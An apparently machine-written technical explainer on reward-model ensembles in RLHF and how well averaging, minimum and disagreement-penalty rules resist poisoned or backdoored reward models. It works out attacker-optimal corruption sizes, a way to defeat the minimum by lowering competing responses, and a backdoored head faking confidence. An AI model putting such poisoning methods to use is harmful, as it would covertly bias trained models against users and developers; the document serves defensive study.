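# Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties against poisoned rewards

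## How reward models are trained, combined and corrupted

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. During training, the language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward-model ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the scores of K reward models, called its members, into a single reward. Researchers turned to ensembles because any one reward model makes mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. An ensemble can also weaken a mistake that someone planted on purpose, by an amount that depends on the rule and, even more, on how many members carry the planted mistake.

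Reward models are part of a wider method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reward models are still used where no program can check the answer, especially for style and tone.

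### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. In some domains they found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores, and equally useful.

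To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

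A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. Each pair raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, so anyone who can swap the two labels can reverse the effect.

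Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant C(x) to every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences or, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the best policy. This is harmless with one reward model, but each member of an ensemble may learn a different constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest or median score across members is then meaningless, since a member could come out lowest simply because its zero is in a different place. They add a small term in training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Christiano and colleagues instead normalized each member's output before averaging.

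The scale of the scores is a separate problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open language model, describes Bradley-Terry scores as unbounded and noisy, with no shared zero across datasets. A change of Δ in one ensemble member's score is therefore meaningful only once the members share a zero and a scale, and Δ has no upper limit under the Bradley-Terry model.

### From scores to a policy

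A policy that chased the score alone would soon drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the model it started from, which is written π_ref. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and E is the average over its own responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average over those responses of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price of drifting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes what happens without the penalty: optimization can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

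This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x).

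If an attacker adds Δ to the score of one response and leaves the other scores unchanged, that response's weight grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β). The combined weight of the other responses doesn't change, so the response's odds, p / (1 − p), grow by the same factor. The same holds for a whole class of responses if all of them receive the same Δ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) includes β = 0.1 among its experimental settings. With that β, adding one point, the lead that corresponds to a 73% preference, multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. A response that the uncorrupted optimum would give one time in a thousand would then appear about 96% of the time.

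If the other members limit the shift in the combined reward to half a point, the factor falls to exp(5), about 148, and the same response appears about 13% of the time. Dilution is this reduction in a corruption's effect between the corrupted member and the combined reward. Halving the shift replaces the odds factor with its square root, so even modest dilution can matter a good deal when Δ/β is large, though the attacker may still have a substantial effect.

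These figures describe the optimum, which a real training run doesn't quite reach. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), only approximates it through many small updates. Some developers also omit the penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers working on long chains of reasoning have recently argued for dropping it as too conservative. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the top-scoring responses, so Δ matters only if it lifts the attacker's response to the top.

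Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without further training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so n controls it in place of β. Coste and colleagues used n up to 12,500, a divergence of roughly 8.4 in natural-logarithm units.

### Three rules for combining scores

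Let r₁, …, r_K be the members' scores for one response. The three main rules are:

- Mean: R = (1/K) Σ rᵢ, the average score, also written r̄.
- Minimum: R = minᵢ rᵢ, the lowest score that any member gives.
- Disagreement penalty: R = r̄ − λ · (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², the average minus λ times the variance among members.

Coste and colleagues brought the three methods together for language models in 2023, calling them mean optimization, worst-case optimization and uncertainty-weighted optimization. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged an ensemble in 2017, and Coste and colleagues credit earlier work in optimization and reinforcement learning for the other two. Eisenstein and colleagues, working at about the same time as Coste's group, tried the mean, the median, the minimum and a penalty that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

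*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single expression, −β log of the average of exp(−rᵢ/β). A very large β gives the mean, and a very small β gives the minimum. If uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution, the expression equals the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β). On this account, choosing among the rules means choosing how much pessimism to apply when the members differ.

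All this work addresses overoptimization. As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score from that model keeps rising, but its true quality improves only for a while and then often declines, because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates. If ensemble members overrate different responses, a combined score should be harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues argue that taking the minimum works as long as one member does not overestimate the reward, and that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting a single faulty member.

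That reasoning does not involve an attacker. Eisenstein and colleagues call the process "semi-adversarial", but the adversary they mean is the policy, which can only exploit errors that already exist. Coste and colleagues came closest to studying bad data when they mislabeled 25% of their preference pairs at random to imitate ordinary disagreement among human annotators. Random mislabeling favors no particular kind of response. A poisoner, who changes or adds training examples to make the trained model behave as they wish, chooses which responses to favor and may also be able to choose which ensemble members go wrong and by how much. The three rules were designed to defend against accidental errors, so any protection they give against poisoning is incidental and holds only where the other members do not share the planted error.

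### Corruption in some members or in all

Of the K ensemble members, m carry the corruption. The corruption is called minority when m < K (typically m = 1) and shared when m = K.

The simplest way for a minority corruption to enter an ensemble is for the developer to download a corrupted reward model. *Rufus-Air* takes its reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model, and a developer building an ensemble could easily use such a model as one of its members. Nothing suggests that this model is unsafe, but the practice gives attackers an opportunity. *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a victim fine-tunes a language model with a reward model that the attacker supplies. The reward model contains a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input includes a certain pattern, called the trigger. Δ is then zero on nearly every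 prompt, so ordinary testing is unlikely to detect the backdoor.

Poisoned labels may also come through a company that supplies them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, note that attackers can sign up as annotators on crowdsourcing sites, come in through an outsourcing firm, or pay existing annotators to give false answers. Manual screening cannot reliably catch these labels, they add, because a strange preference may be an honest one. The training software may also corrupt the data. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, describe a training platform that finds pairs in the user's preference data on a topic of interest to the attacker and swaps their chosen and rejected responses.

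A dishonest labeler or a tampered platform can corrupt every member of the ensemble, depending on how the developer sets up training. A vendor's labels stay confined to one member only if the developer trains no other member on them. If the developer pools all vendors' labels and trains every member on the pool, m rises from one to K with no extra effort by the attacker. A tampered platform that runs all K training jobs also raises m to K.

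Ensemble members normally draw their training data from one shared pool of comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained the five members of their standard ensemble on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Members trained on less data performed worse, which was a good reason to share all of it. Christiano and colleagues gave each member its own random resample of the comparisons, but such a resample still contains about 63% of the distinct comparisons. A labeler with a few hundred false entries would therefore reach every member in either design, and the members would share the resulting corruption. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) describes this kind of attacker, a single annotator whose prompts and labels enter the reward model's training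 data.

Reward models built on the same base model can also share its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. In scoring one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across all ten, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about affection and relationships higher. They traced the difference to the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on varying amounts of preference data.

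Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar with base models that differed only in their pretraining random seed. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more on which responses scored highest than models from different runs did. Both results concern biases that nobody planted. They show that reward models inherit traits from their base model, as they would have to for a planted trait to reach them, but leave open whether a deliberate backdoor would survive the process. Varying the base model also does nothing about poisoned labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained all the members for a given task on the same annotations, regardless of pretraining run.

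### Inflation and suppression

An attacker can inflate the scores of responses it wants (Δ above zero) or suppress the scores of responses it wants to remove (Δ below zero). Wu and colleagues call these promotion and demotion. A seller who wants a chatbot to recommend its product would inflate the responses that name it. As examples of suppression, Wu and colleagues describe a firm that wants a competitor's product to look worse and someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving vaccine information when users ask about an infectious disease.

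The formula for the optimum also covers suppression, where Δ is negative. With β = 0.1 and Δ = −1, a response that the policy would otherwise give 90% of the time drops to about one time in 2,400. Users would find a missing good answer harder to notice than a strange output.

With a single reward model, poisoning that lowers scores is nearly interchangeable with poisoning that raises them. Lowering one response's score by a point has the same effect on the policy as raising the score of every other response to that prompt by a point, because the two sets of scores differ only by a constant. Swapping the labels of a preference pair pushes one response's score up and the other's down. The equivalence also holds for an ensemble that takes the mean of its members' scores. It fails for the minimum, which responds differently to a member that scores too high than to one that scores too low, and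 for the disagreement penalty, which lowers the reward in both cases.

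## Averaging the scores or taking the lowest

Suppose an attacker controls m of the K members and adds Δ to the score that each of them gives one response. The mean becomes

R′ = (1/K)(Σ rᵢ + mΔ) = r̄ + mΔ/K.

The combined reward rises by mΔ/K, and the response's odds under the best policy grow by a factor of exp(mΔ/(Kβ)). With K = 5, m = 1, Δ = 10 and β = 2, training on the corrupted model alone would multiply the odds by exp(10/2) = e⁵, or about 148. Averaging the five members reduces the shift to 2 points and the factor to e, about 2.7. If the uncorrupted optimum gives the response 1% of the time, training on the corrupted model alone raises that to 60%, while training on the average raises it to 2.7%.

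A ten-point shift is well within the range of scores that ordinary reward models give. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) scored one preference dataset with five reward models built on different base models. Depending on the model, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about 14 to 30 points.

### What averaging leaves open

Averaging five reward models divides the effect of one poisoned model by five, but it does not limit that effect. An attacker who knows that the developer averages five models can plant Δ = 50 instead of 10, which raises the combined reward by ten points. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They studied distributed training, in which many machines each send a proposed update to a central server, and some machines may be "Byzantine", meaning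 they can send anything. If the server combines the proposals by any weighted sum with nonzero weights, a single Byzantine machine can set the result to any value. It subtracts the other machines' weighted contributions from the target value and divides the remainder by its own weight to get the update it sends.

Unequal weights therefore don't solve the problem. A developer could set the corrupted member's weight to zero, but would need to know which member is corrupted, as Blanchard and colleagues note. The attacker they consider also sees what the other machines propose. Someone attacking a reward ensemble needs less information, because shifting the average by a chosen amount takes only a rough idea of K.

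An attacker who supplies a finished reward model can set Δ to 50 or any other value. Reaching 50 is harder for an attacker who can only falsify labels, because each mislabeled pair contributes a gradient on the scores proportional to σ(−gap), where the gap is the lead the model already gives the falsely preferred response. At a gap of 10, the gradient is about 0.00005 of its maximum, so ordinary training has nearly stopped widening the gap. I therefore expect the mean to do better against false labels confined to one ensemble member than against a downloaded member that was already corrupted.

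### Limiting each member's scores

A developer can close the gap by capping each member's contribution. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues for bounded rewards on other grounds, mainly that very large scores destabilize training. It replaces the raw score with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the same reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

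They used a single reward model, but the same function can be applied to each ensemble member's score before averaging. Δ then can't move the average by more than m/K, however large it is, or 0.2 if one member in five is corrupted. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds by at most e², about 7.4, while a single corrupted model with the same cap could multiply them by up to e¹⁰, about 22,000. The cap has to be applied before averaging. If the developer averages the raw scores first, Δ = 50 still adds ten points to the average, and the sigmoid then gives a response that is only as good as the reference a nearly perfect score of 0.99995 instead of 0.5.

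Standardizing, which means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, is a more common adjustment. How well it works depends on where the two statistics come from. Yan and colleagues compute them once for each reward model on a fixed dataset. This defeats an attacker who multiplies all of a model's scores by five. It does little against a backdoor, because the trigger doesn't occur in the dataset and the statistics look like those of a clean model. If a model's standard deviation is 2.6, a triggered Δ of 50 still raises the score by about 19 standard deviations.

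Computing the statistics afresh for each prompt does limit a corrupted member's influence. Some training methods sample a group of G responses to a prompt and compare them with one another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward within such a group before adding the rewards together. Its rewards measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct and has the right format, but the same arithmetic applies to an ensemble. With two responses per prompt, the standardized scores are always −0.71 and +0.71, whether the raw gap was 0.1 or 50, so the sum is a majority vote. Four honest members that agree outvote one corrupted member regardless of Δ, but if they split two against two, the corrupted member's score determines the result.

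A poisoned member can have more influence in a larger group, because the highest standardized score a response can get in a group of G responses is (G − 1)/√G, which is 3.75 for a group of 16. If four honest members each place the attacker's response one standard deviation below average, their total of −4 slightly outweighs the poisoned member's 3.75, and the response ends up just below average. If one of the four is neutral, the response comes out above average. Standardizing also discards information, since a member that hardly separates the responses gets as much influence as one that separates them widely.

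It also matters whether rewards are standardized before or after they are added. *GDPO* is a response to the usual practice of adding the rewards first and standardizing the total. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, explains that when rewards have very different scales, the one with the highest variance dominates the standard deviation of the total. In an ensemble, a member with a planted Δ of 50 would dominate in the same way, and dividing by the inflated standard deviation would shrink the unpoisoned members' differences to almost nothing.

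A cap can also apply only to high scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use log σ(r − r_ref), which levels off at zero for high scores and keeps falling almost linearly for low ones. They wanted to stop rewarding tiny improvements in responses that are already good. With a KL coefficient of 1, raising a response's win rate against the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under raw scores and by about 1.01 under the transformed ones.

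The transform limits an attacker who inflates scores much more than one who lowers them. For a response level with the reference, inflating the raw score by 10 raises the transformed score by only 0.69, while lowering it by 10 reduces the transformed score by 9.3. Averaging such scores therefore protects strongly against inflation but does little against suppression beyond dividing its effect by K. Taking the minimum is lopsided in the same way, but to a greater degree.

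### The minimum: a ceiling and a veto

Taking the lowest score keeps the combined reward at or below every uncorrupted member's score, no matter how much the corrupted members inflate theirs.

Suppose five members score a response 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, so the minimum is 0.8. Raising the 0.8 by ten points or ten thousand only raises the minimum to 0.9, and raising any other score doesn't change it. In either case, the minimum is the lowest score among the members that weren't inflated. Even if the attacker controls four members, the minimum can't exceed the fifth member's score, which is at most 1.2.

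The guarantee needs only one honest member, but that member must not overrate the response, and honest reward models have faults too. If all of them overrate long, confident answers, they do little to limit a corrupted member that inflates the scores of long, confident answers recommending a certain product. The honest members' scores still cap the lowest score, but the cap is too high. Each member the attacker takes over also leaves fewer honest ones to catch such mistakes, and with m = K − 1 the developer again relies on a single reward model.

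Against suppression, taking the minimum can be worse than averaging. If the corrupted member lowers its score far enough, that score becomes the minimum, and the honest members have no influence on the result. Lowering the 0.8 member by ten points takes the combined reward from 0.8 to −9.2, a drop of the full Δ, while lowering the 1.2 member by the same amount produces a drop of 9.6. The mean would fall by only 2 points in either case. With β = 2, a response that the policy would otherwise give 90% of the time falls to about 77% with the mean, and to less than 6% with the minimum when the reward drops by the full Δ.

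The table below uses the same five scores, with Δ = ±10 and β = 2, assuming the attacker corrupts the lowest-scoring members. Each cell gives the change in the combined reward, with the effect on the response's odds in parentheses.

| Corrupted members | Mean, inflation | Mean, suppression | Minimum, inflation | Minimum, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | +2 (×2.7) | −2 (÷2.7) | +0.1 (×1.05) | −10 (÷148) |
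| 3 of 5 | +6 (×20) | −6 (÷20) | +0.3 (×1.16) | −10 (÷148) |
| 5 of 5 | +10 (×148) | −10 (÷148) | +10 (×148) | −10 (÷148) |

Softening the minimum weakens a single member's veto but doesn't remove it. Hahami and colleagues connect the two rules with the expression −β log of the average of exp(−rᵢ/β), which lies between the mean and the minimum. Each member alone would multiply a response's probability by a weight of exp(rᵢ/β). Averaging the scores gives the geometric mean of those weights, and Hahami's expression gives their harmonic mean, which small values dominate. If five members agree and an attacker then raises one score by ten points, the response's odds grow by a factor of 1.25, and a larger increase can't push the factor past that. If the attacker lowers the score by ten points instead, the odds shrink by a factor of about 30, and a larger decrease shrinks them further. Hahami and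 colleagues note this sensitivity to a single low score when β is small, but they treat it as a statistical estimation problem.

Taking the lowest score lets any one ensemble member veto a response, which is the purpose of the rule when errors are accidental. Hahami and colleagues give an example in which eight of ten members score a suspect response highly and two score it low, and a pessimistic rule follows the two. The rule can also reject good responses. Yan and colleagues suggest this is acceptable because a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one because of an unfairly low score can still find another, while an unfairly high score may lead it in a wrong direction. In their training runs, taking the lowest score beat taking the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

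That argument depends on the low scores being scattered. An attacker who wants a chatbot to stop giving vaccine information would lower the score of every response that contains it, so that the responses the attacker prefers score higher. A developer mainly worried about planted advertisements has good reason to choose the minimum, but the mean is safer if the worry is that someone will remove true or useful answers.

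### Promoting a response by lowering the others

The veto also lets an attacker get around the ceiling. Suppose the corrupted member leaves the score of the attacker's chosen response alone and lowers the score of every other response to the prompt by ten points. The minimum for the chosen response stays at its honest value, while the minimum for every other response drops by about ten. The best policy depends only on differences between scores, so the chosen response's odds grow by a factor of about e⁵, as if the developer had trained on the corrupted model alone. Under the mean, the same attack would gain 2 points, exactly as much as inflating the chosen response's score directly.

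The ceiling therefore limits a response's score but not its lead over other responses. To limit the lead as well, the developer has to stop a member from shifting its baseline. Subtracting the member's typical score for the prompt from each of its scores does this. The ten-point drop for the ordinary responses becomes a ten-point rise for the chosen one, and taking the minimum discards that rise.

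### A common zero point and scale

Taking the minimum requires a common zero point even when nobody is attacking, because Bradley-Terry scores include a free constant C(x). For example, if one member scores responses A and B at 6 and 4, and another scores them at 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum becomes 6 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. The mean favors A by half a point in both cases.

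The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add during training to prevent this is the second term of the following loss, where r⁺ is the chosen response's score and r⁻ the rejected one's:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η (r⁺ + r⁻)², with η small and positive.

The first term depends only on the gap between the scores. For any gap g, the second term is smallest when the scores are g/2 and −g/2, so it fixes the zero point halfway between them without pushing the gap wider or narrower. In the example, the first member's scores become 1 and −1 and the second's become −0.5 and 0.5, so A's lowest score is half a point higher than B's. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a single response is toxic, have no free constant, so they don't need this correction.

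Developers can't assume that a downloaded model was trained with this penalty. Hugging Face's TRL training library offers it as an option but leaves it off by default, and the library's documentation page, *Reward Modeling*, recommends η = 0.01. An attacker who supplies a model has good reason to leave the penalty out. For ensemble members from outside, the developer has to set the zero point after training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes one method, which, before taking the minimum, corrects each member's score using that member's scores for held-out responses to the same prompt.

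The protection depends on the choice of zero point. Subtracting the average over a group of G responses lets the attacker's response lower the scores of the others. If it is one of 16, the corrupted member's scores for the other fifteen settle at −Δ/16 instead of zero, and an attacker with no limit on Δ can make Δ large enough to compensate for the division by 16. One odd response barely shifts a percentile. Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and use the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference.

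Dividing by the group's standard deviation also stops the leak, so the attacker can't promote anything, but the corrupted member still spoils much of the training signal. In a group of 16, it gives the fifteen ordinary responses −0.25 each, however large Δ is. If all the honest members score one of these responses above −0.25, its minimum is exactly −0.25, so the reward no longer separates good responses from average ones. Sabotage is easier when the scores have no common zero point, because a member that gives every response −100 makes the minimum constant. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy learns nothing from a constant reward.

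Differences in scale distort both the average and the minimum. Yan and colleagues compared five reward models. The least accurate picked the preferred response 79% of the time and had the widest spread of scores, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Another was right 92% of the time and had a standard deviation of 2.6. In a plain average, the less accurate model would have about 1.7 times the influence of the other. The five models' average scores also differed, from −1.0 for one model to 6.7 for another. The minimum of those two would usually be the first model's score. Yan and colleagues propose standardizing each model's scores by their own mean and standard deviation, though they didn't train a policy on the combined scores. Standardizing corrects the scale and the overall average, but it doesn't remove the constant in each model's scores that varies from prompt to prompt.

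### Mixing a trusted score with the worst case

Yan and colleagues consider the pure minimum too cautious. Their method, Reward-Robust RLHF, maximizes a weighted sum of two objectives:

w · J(r̂) + (1 − w) · minᵢ J(rᵢ).

Here J(r) is the standard KL-penalized objective, and w is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The nominal reward r̂ is the developer's best single estimate, and the second term is the worst case across the ensemble. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary training on one reward, and w = 0 gives pure worst-case training. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 did best on average in the paper's experiments.

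The ensemble consists of five small output layers, or heads, on one shared language model. Each head produces a mean score and a standard deviation, which Yan and colleagues interpret as the head's confidence. The nominal reward for each response is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. In training, an ordinary reward model first learns from the preference pairs, and the heads then learn to match targets computed from its predicted preferences. If this model gives the chosen response a probability p̂ of winning, the target is α(p̂ − ½) for the chosen response and the negative of that for the rejected one, where α is a fixed scale. All heads therefore share a zero point and a range.

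The nominal part of the combined reward passes on any error in the head chosen to supply it. Suppose the worst case is taken separately for each response, w = 0.6, and one of five heads is corrupted and adds Δ = 10. If another head supplies the nominal reward, the inflation can affect only the minimum, and the combined reward rises by at most 0.04 in the example with scores from 0.8 to 1.2. If the corrupted head supplies it, the combined reward rises by about wΔ, or 6 points. That is three times the shift under the mean, and with β = 2 it multiplies the odds by about 20 instead of 2.7. The mixture does worse than the mean against inflation whenever the corrupted head is the nominal one and w exceeds m/K, the fraction of heads that are corrupted.

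A corrupted head can suppress the reward whether or not it is the nominal one. If it isn't, it still sets the minimum and lowers the reward by about (1 − w)Δ, or 4 points, which is twice the drop under the mean. If it is the nominal head, the reward falls by the full 10 points.

The attacker may be able to decide which case applies, because the selection relies on a standard deviation that the head itself produces. A head with a backdoor could output a tiny standard deviation whenever the trigger appears and an ordinary one otherwise. The corrupted head would then become the nominal model on exactly the prompts the attacker cares about. A developer could avoid this by choosing the nominal model in advance, for instance one trained in-house on trusted labels, and using outside models only in the worst-case term. An outside model could then do almost nothing by inflating its scores, though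 it could still lower the combined score by rating a response poorly.

In the design that Yan and colleagues tested, corruption is unlikely to stay in one head, because all five heads copy their targets from the same first-stage model, even though each trains on a different fifth of the data. If poisoned labels corrupt that model, every head learns the corrupted preferences, and the nominal score and the minimum rise together.

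## Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

The disagreement penalty lowers the reward whenever one member's score moves away from the others, whether up or down. A minority of members that inflate their scores can therefore raise the reward only by a limited amount, and past a certain point more inflation lowers it. A minority that suppress their scores lower the reward more than they would under the mean, and sometimes more than under the minimum.

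In ordinary training, the penalty steers a policy away from responses on which the members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained policies with PPO on ensembles that had learned from data with 25% of the labels wrong. The variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1. The members' errors in those runs were accidental. The penalty's effect on planted errors can mostly be worked out from its formula.

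### The most a minority can gain

Suppose the K − m honest members all give a response the same score, and the m corrupted members give it that score plus Δ. The average rises by mΔ/K. Each honest score then lies mΔ/K below the average, and each corrupted score lies (K − m)Δ/K above it. Averaging the squares of these distances over all K members gives a variance of m(K − m)Δ²/K², so the combined reward changes by

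mΔ/K − λ · m(K − m)Δ²/K².

The gain grows in proportion to Δ and the penalty in proportion to Δ², so the penalty overtakes the gain if Δ is large enough. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the attacker does best with Δ = K / (2λ(K − m)), which raises the reward by

m / (4λ(K − m)).

That is half of what the same Δ would gain under the mean. The gain falls to zero at twice that Δ, which is K / (λ(K − m)), and any larger inflation lowers the reward. The table gives the values for K = 5 and λ = 0.5, a setting Coste and colleagues used. These figures, like the other bounds and worked examples below, come from the formulas, not from experiments.

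| Corrupted members | Δ with the largest gain | Largest gain | Δ at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 of 5 | none | no limit | never |

An attacker who corrupts one member in five and sets Δ = 10 lowers the response's reward by 6 points, whereas the mean alone would have raised it by 2. The attacker gains only if Δ is below 2.5. Someone who supplies a finished reward model and roughly knows K and λ can aim for 1.25, where the gain is largest. Someone who can only falsify labels has less control over Δ and could easily overshoot.

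If all five members have the same corruption, their scores rise together, so the variance stays at zero and the reward rises by the full Δ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that disagreement among members gives no information about an error they all share.

Even a gain of 0.125 points can have a large effect, because the policy responds to the gain divided by β. With β = 0.1, the gain multiplies the response's odds by exp(1.25), about 3.5. With β = 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in several PPO runs, the factor is exp(12.5), or about 270,000. λ matters just as much, because the largest gain is inversely proportional to it. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, so a developer might see no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. But against a planted error, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises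 the attacker's largest gain from 0.125 to 0.625 and, with β = 0.1, the odds factor from 3.5 to about 520.

A value of λ also can't be reused with a different set of reward models without checking the scale of their scores. Doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so the same λ penalizes disagreement twice as heavily relative to the reward.

### Subtracting the standard deviation

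The standard deviation is in the same units as the scores, so a penalty based on it avoids this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract one standard deviation from the mean. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, subtract an adjustable multiple of it, using an ensemble of small trainable add-ons to one language model. They also subtract a running average of past uncertainty from each penalty, which shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by about the same amount and so has little effect on which response scores highest. *GEM* (2026) uses the same kind of penalized mean in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data. There it serves as a cautious estimate of an action's value, because choosing the best of many candidates tends to favor overestimates.

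With the standard deviation, the size of Δ no longer decides whether inflation pays. If the honest members agree, the reward changes by

Δ · (m − √(m(K − m))) / K

when Δ is positive. The bracket is negative if m is less than half of K and positive if m is more than half. Inflation by a minority therefore always lowers the reward, and inflation by a majority always raises it, without limit. With five members, each point of inflation changes the reward by −0.2 if one member is corrupted, −0.09 if two are, +0.11 if three are and +0.4 if four are. The variance penalty, by contrast, allows even a single corrupted member a small gain but limits the gain for a majority of any size short of all five.

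A developer can move the threshold by changing the weight on the standard deviation. With a weight of c, m corrupted members out of K can raise the penalized reward by inflating their scores only if m/(K − m) exceeds c². A weight of 2 is just enough to stop four corrupted members out of five, and a weight of 0.5 is just enough to stop one out of five. This formula uses the population standard deviation, which divides by K, as Zhai and colleagues and *GEM* do. Dividing by K − 1 instead moves the threshold for a weight of 1 slightly above one half.

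Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation can lower the reward when one member's score rises. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a way to see why in *DARC*, a method for choosing among candidate responses when people's ratings differ. They imagine an adversary who reweights the ratings to make their average as low as possible, within a limit on how uneven the weights may be. The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation equals this worst case only if no rating needs a negative weight. Otherwise it is lower than the adversary could make the average, because the adversary cannot use negative weights. For example, if one member in five has an inflated score, subtracting one standard deviation gives that member a weight of −0.2, so the reward falls as its score rises. The adversary could do no more than ignore that member, which would leave the reward at the honest score.

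### When the honest members already disagree

Honest members rarely give identical scores. Write d for the corrupted members' average score before the tampering, minus the honest members' average. With the variance penalty, the Δ that gains the most becomes

K / (2λ(K − m)) − d,

and the gain vanishes at twice that value. Members that start out lower than the rest have more room to rise before the penalty catches them.

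With the earlier scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 and λ = 0.5, an attacker who controls the member that gave 0.8 can raise the combined reward by at most 0.18, at Δ = 1.5. If the attacker instead controls the member that gave 1.2, the maximum is 0.08, at Δ = 1. A member that starts three points below four agreeing members can raise the reward by more than 1.4 points, but most of that increase only undoes the effect of its own low score. The combined reward still can't exceed the honest members' average by more than m / (4λ(K − m)), which is 0.125 here. Disagreement among the honest members lowers that limit.

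Under the standard-deviation rule, inflation by a minority is guaranteed to lower the reward only when the honest members agree exactly. When they disagree, a small amount of inflation can raise it. In the same example, raising the 0.8 by 0.4 brings that member closer to the others and increases the reward by about 0.1. Raising it by more than about 1.1 lowers the reward.

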